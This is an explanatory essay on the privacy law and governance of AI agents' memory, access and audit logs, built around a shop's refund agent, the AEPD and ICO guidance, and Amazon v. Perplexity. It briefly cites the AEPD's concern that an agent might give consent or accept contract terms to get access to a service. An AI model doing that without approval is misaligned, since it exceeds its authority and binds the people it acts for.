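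Inherited labels also fail if the agent doesn't record all its sources. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) distinguishes unsupported memories from valid ones that cite only part of the history they are based on. If the missing source is the restricted one, the memory's label will be too permissive. The harness could instead base the label on everything that was in the context when the agent wrote the memory, which is safer but restricts more memories than necessary.

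Deletion has similar problems. Suppose the shop deletes 1% of its messages at random, along with every memory derived from them. A memory based on four messages has a 3.9% chance of being deleted ($1 - 0.99^4$), and one based on 100 messages has a 63% chance. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 3.8% of memories when each covered four turns, but 73.0% when each summarised a whole session. Memories based on only a few messages are therefore much easier to delete selectively.

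An agent may still be able to work out a deleted fact from related memories. *MemCut* (2026) tested 16 combinations of memory systems and models. In 12 of them, the facts most often recoverable after deletion were those that follow from a chain of relationships. A search for records to delete may miss the related ones because they tend not to share the wording of the deletion request.

Some systems mark old records as withdrawn instead of removing them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that Graphiti, one such memory system, returns withdrawn records by default. If the harness puts one in the context, the withdrawal is stated but not enforced, so it depends on the model to detect the mark and follow it.

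For highly sensitive files, the shop could have the agent save only a reference, such as "see investigation file 88", instead of a summary. The agent would then have to reopen the file each time it needed the contents, and the database would check the employee's current access. This would take an extra call and more tokens, but the shop would not have to track a copy of the file in the memory store.

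## Who decides what an agent may read and remember

Labels and access checks enforce rules that people have chosen. For the refund agent, several parties have a say in that choice:

| Party | What it controls | What it may want |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | What she tells the agent, and her legal rights over data about her | A quick refund and no lasting record of her hospital stay |
| The shop | The agent's data, tools and memory store | Enough history to spot fraud |
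| Staff who use the agent | Their own requests and settings | Fast answers, and no log of everything they ask |
| The model's developer | Its terms on retention and training | Data for improving models and detecting misuse |
| Suppliers and outside websites | Contracts, logins and technical blocks | Secrecy for their prices, and control over automated visitors |
| Regulators and courts | Interpretation and penalties | Compliance they can check |

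Suppose the customer with the kettle has made four other claims this year and asks the shop to delete everything its agent remembers about her. The shop wants to keep the claims because a fifth may point to fraud, but it can't waive her rights. The model's developer may also hold copies of her messages under its own terms. The carrier's website could show when the kettle arrived, but the carrier's terms may ban automated visitors, and the customer can't waive those terms.

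The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, whoever holds it, so ownership of the data doesn't settle who decides what an agent may read and remember. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Most duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor.

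Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD, applies these roles to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). On its reasoning, the shop is the controller for refunds, and a company that runs the model for the shop is normally a processor. If that company also retrains its models on customers' messages, it does so for its own purpose and needs a separate legal basis. The AEPD also warns that an agent might give consent or enter a contract to get access to a service. The shop should therefore require staff approval before its agent accepts any terms.

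### What data-protection law asks of an agent's operator

Purpose limitation means the shop may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones. Data minimisation means it may process only the data those purposes require. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could download the whole list, but it could instead ask the organiser about that one person.

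The principle applies to each step as well as to the whole task. In another of the AEPD's examples, an agent that checks an email's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the email needs the name but not an analysis of the text. Likewise, the refund agent needs an address only if it has to arrange a collection.

Memory is harder to justify. The AEPD discusses a customer-service agent that stores past complaints to give better answers later. The controller has to consider whether the agent needs past customers' personal data at all, and what entitles it to use one customer's data in another's case. The note about late parcels on 2 March raises little difficulty because it needs no names, but a note that a particular customer "complains a lot" is much harder to defend.

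People also have rights to see, correct and erase their data, to restrict its use and to object to it. The AEPD expects both the agent's memory and its activity logs to support these rights from the design stage. The shop must therefore be able to find every note about one customer, including notes that don't use her name. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as data the shop needs for legal claims. The shop might have to delete the note about her hospital stay from the agent's memory but keep the record of her payment.

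Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as lasting harm or exclusion. It probably doesn't cover a decision about a £40 goodwill refund, but it could cover closing a customer's account for suspected fraud or refusing a refund that consumer law guarantees. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of the limits on automated decisions, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*, but people can still contest significant ones and ask for human intervention.

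Putting a person at the end of the process is not enough. According to the AEPD, a reviewer needs authority to change the result, training, independence, relevant information and time. A clerk who approves 60 refusals an hour from the agent's own summaries lacks at least the time and the information. If the agent overlooked the carrier note, its summary will probably omit it too.

### Where open-ended tasks fit badly

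The shop can say in advance what data a refund decision requires. But given an instruction such as "sort out our unhappy customers", the agent may start with complaints, discover that it needs delivery records, and then find that staff emails explain the delays. Each step may be reasonable, yet nobody could have listed the necessary data at the start.

Organisations can define a purpose so broadly that everything an agent does fits it. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, lists purposes "set too broadly" among the new risks of agents in its Tech Futures report of January 2026. Lewis Silkin's *ICO Tech Futures report* (2026) advises organisations to set a specific purpose for each processing activity, however open-ended the agent's abilities are.

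Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argues that agents fundamentally challenge laws built on consent, purpose limitation and a line between personal and non-personal data. The AEPD, however, thinks that extra data, recipients and purposes depend on how an organisation configures its agents and aren't inherent in the technology.

The AEPD's view is convincing for a shop, which can divide "unhappy customers" into refunds, late deliveries and faulty goods, and give the agent a separate list of data for each. It is less convincing for a personal assistant whose user may ask for anything. The assistant could request permission as each need arises, but that brings back the problem of users who click "allow" without reading. Permission is harder still when the data is about other people. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, gives the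 example of an agent that seeks access to a user's contacts to send invitations, which the user can approve without the contacts having any say.

The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026 and questioned whether a general explanation of the processing before the work starts is enough when sources and recipients can change on every run. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO accepts that notices and approval steps during the work would add friction, but suggests that they may be necessary.

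### Official frameworks and their legal force

Most official documents about agents don't create new duties. The ICO's January report states that it isn't guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published the same month, is voluntary. In November, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data-protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agents that the ICO co-sponsored.

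| Document | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ICO report, January 2026 | Clear purposes, and no connection to databases a task doesn't need | None of its own |
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | Limits on an agent's tools and data before deployment, with people accountable for it | Voluntary |
| AEPD guide, February 2026 | Memory divided by purpose, case and user, with strict retention periods | None of its own, but it explains duties under the GDPR |
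| ICO call for evidence, October 2026 | An owner, a set purpose and set permissions for each agent | Current expectations, which may feed into later guidance |
| Global Privacy Assembly resolution, November 2026 | Agents that protect privacy | Not binding |

The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is due later. Until then, none of the documents in the table are legally binding on a shop, but it still has to comply with the law they interpret.

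Regulators also influence products before launch. Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies, engaged with developers over about 180 AI products, including agents. Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026) describes this work as voluntary and aimed at changing designs early. In December 2026, the DPC confirmed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it was discussing agents and related model training with several global companies.

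The AEPD's guide includes a rule specific enough to test a design against, the "Rule of 2", which came from browser security. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing information from uncontrolled sources, accessing sensitive data and acting automatically. The refund agent reads strangers' messages, looks up private orders and makes payments, so it has all three. Under the rule, staff would have to approve its payments, which would remove most of the savings. The AEPD calls the rule a simplified minimum and recommends a full risk assessment as well, so it doesn't offer a £200 limit as a substitute for supervision. The shop might still argue that the limit and a database restricted to the customer's own orders keep the danger small.

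### Confidentiality terms written for human readers

Suppose eleven kettle manufacturers each give a shop their fault rates in confidence so that staff can handle returns. A clerk looks up one figure at a time, but an agent can combine all eleven, rank the brands and use the ranking when it negotiates wholesale prices. The agent discloses none of the figures, but each manufacturer may still object to how it used them.

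Mayer Brown's *Managing Data Governance Risks Of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a contract that lets employees use information doesn't necessarily permit an agent to index it, keep it in memory or process it autonomously. The law firm also argues that labels such as "confidential" rely on human judgement and on the limited amount one person can read. A document that is safe for a salesperson to read may be unsuitable for an agent that can also read thousands of other customers' prices.

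Its proposed remedies include:

- a "derivatives" clause that extends confidentiality to whatever the agent infers from the data
- a duty on the agent's provider to return or destroy those inferences when the contract ends
- permissions that the company can change without renegotiating the contract
- regular reviews of what access the agent needs, instead of automatic inheritance of its user's rights

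This is a law firm's advice, not a court ruling, and the answer under an older contract will depend on its wording. The derivatives clause could also be hard to apply. If the agent learns from eleven manufacturers' figures that cheap thermostats fail early, someone has to decide whether that lesson belongs to all eleven or to none. The shop would need to record which sources each inference came from.

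### Platforms that don't want agents: Amazon and Perplexity

A user may let an agent into her account on a website whose owner doesn't want it there. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on this. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't permitted, and Perplexity chose not to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

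In March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon against Perplexity, finding that an AI agent's access could be unlawful even when the user had permitted it (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

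On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* shows that the ruling depended heavily on the route the data took. The user's browser communicates with Amazon. The agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court held that the anti-hacking law concerns access by a person and that the agent is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026), so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers.

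Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but in September the court left the ruling in place. Amazon then amended its lawsuit. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December the district judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

The August ruling rejects a preliminary order under two computer-access laws, and the court limited the ruling to the evidence before it. It doesn't oblige websites to admit agents. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* suggests that platforms may turn instead to their terms of service and technical blocks to keep them out. The ruling may also be little help to an agent that runs in a different place from Perplexity's. If the refund agent signed in to an American carrier's website from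 the shop's own servers, the shop's computers would contact the carrier's directly, the fact that was missing in Perplexity's case.

### What users can control in an assistant's memory

Users of personal assistants can make some of these decisions themselves. The main developers gave them different controls when they expanded memory in 2025. OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as a list of saved memories, and users could turn off either one. They could also view the list and delete entries, but deleting a conversation didn't delete the memories saved from it. Anthropic gave Claude a written summary that users could read and edit, kept a separate memory for each project, and let people import memories from other assistants or export them from Claude. Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default but let users turn it off. All three offered temporary chats that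 weren't added to memory.

Editing a list of memories gives users less control than it appears to. If a user deletes the saved entry "has a nut allergy" but keeps the conversation in which she mentioned the allergy, an assistant that searches past conversations can find it again. Telling the assistant to disregard the allergy gives her even less control, because the data remains stored. The AEPD therefore distinguishes such prompts from switching off storage.

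The ICO and the UK's competition regulator published advice for users in November 2026. Infobae's *El regulador de datos del Reino Unido advirtió a las empresas* (2026) reports that they recommend starting with the most limited mode, checking whether each permission is for one task or permanent, and returning to the settings from time to time. They also advise users to learn how to switch off, edit or delete an assistant's memory. This advice is demanding, because users have to keep up with settings that developers can change.

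The shop's customer doesn't even have these controls. The shop keeps the refund agent's notes about her in its own data store, not in her account, so she has to ask the shop what it holds. The shop could give her a page that lists the notes and lets her correct them, but it would probably hide any note about a fraud investigation, so the page would be incomplete when she had most reason to check it.

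### What an audit record must hold

If the customer or an auditor disputes a refund decision months later, the shop has to reconstruct what information the agent had when it decided, and the final message to the customer won't be enough for that.

| What to record | In the kettle case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context of each call | The rule, the messages, the order record and the carrier note, in order | Nobody can tell whether the note was present when the agent chose to pay |
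| Data versions | Order 4417 as it stood on 3 April | A later correction to the delivery date makes a sound decision look careless |
| Permissions in force | This customer's orders only, and refunds up to £200 | A fact that the system withheld looks like one the agent overlooked |
| Model and harness versions, with settings | The model release, the search weights and the degree of randomness | A rerun may test a different decision rule |
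| Actions and approvals | The £40 request, the payment and any approval by staff | The model's error is hard to distinguish from a fault in the payment software |

The AEPD likewise recommends recording the inputs to a decision, the data passed between steps, and the settings that control randomness, so that an investigator can feed them back into the system.

Instead of saving the full context at every call, the shop can store each item once and record which items went into each call, including any summary that replaced older text. If each of 60 calls adds 500 tokens to the history, 60 complete copies total 915,000 tokens, while the history itself is only 30,000.

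Even a complete record may not be enough to reproduce the decision. The provider may have withdrawn the model or never disclosed the model's private reasoning. If the model is still available, one rerun isn't enough, so the shop should repeat the call many times, as in the test of the carrier note.

But a record detailed enough to explain a decision copies all the personal data that went into it. For the customer with the late return, that includes her hospital stay. The AEPD describes logs as a safeguard that can turn into excessive surveillance of users, who in the shop's case include its own staff. It sees a particular danger where one model serves several parts of an organisation, because the model's log then gathers data about the same people from all of them. It recommends that a shared model record little more than the source and type of each request. The organisation can then keep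 the content in separate logs for each purpose, replace names with codes and set expiry dates.

How long to keep the content depends on when disputes arise. In England, a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. If the shop handles 20,000 claims a year and keeps every full record for six years, it will hold 120,000 records. If 90% of disputes arise within six months, the shop could cover those by keeping full records for six months, and it would hold only about 10,000 at a time. It could keep the records of open disputes for longer.

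For older cases, the shop could keep the decision, the version numbers and a cryptographic hash of each item, which is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the text. If a customer later produced her original message, the shop could check it against the hash. But a hash can't restore a message that nobody kept, so in about one dispute in ten the shop might be unable to show why its agent decided as it did.
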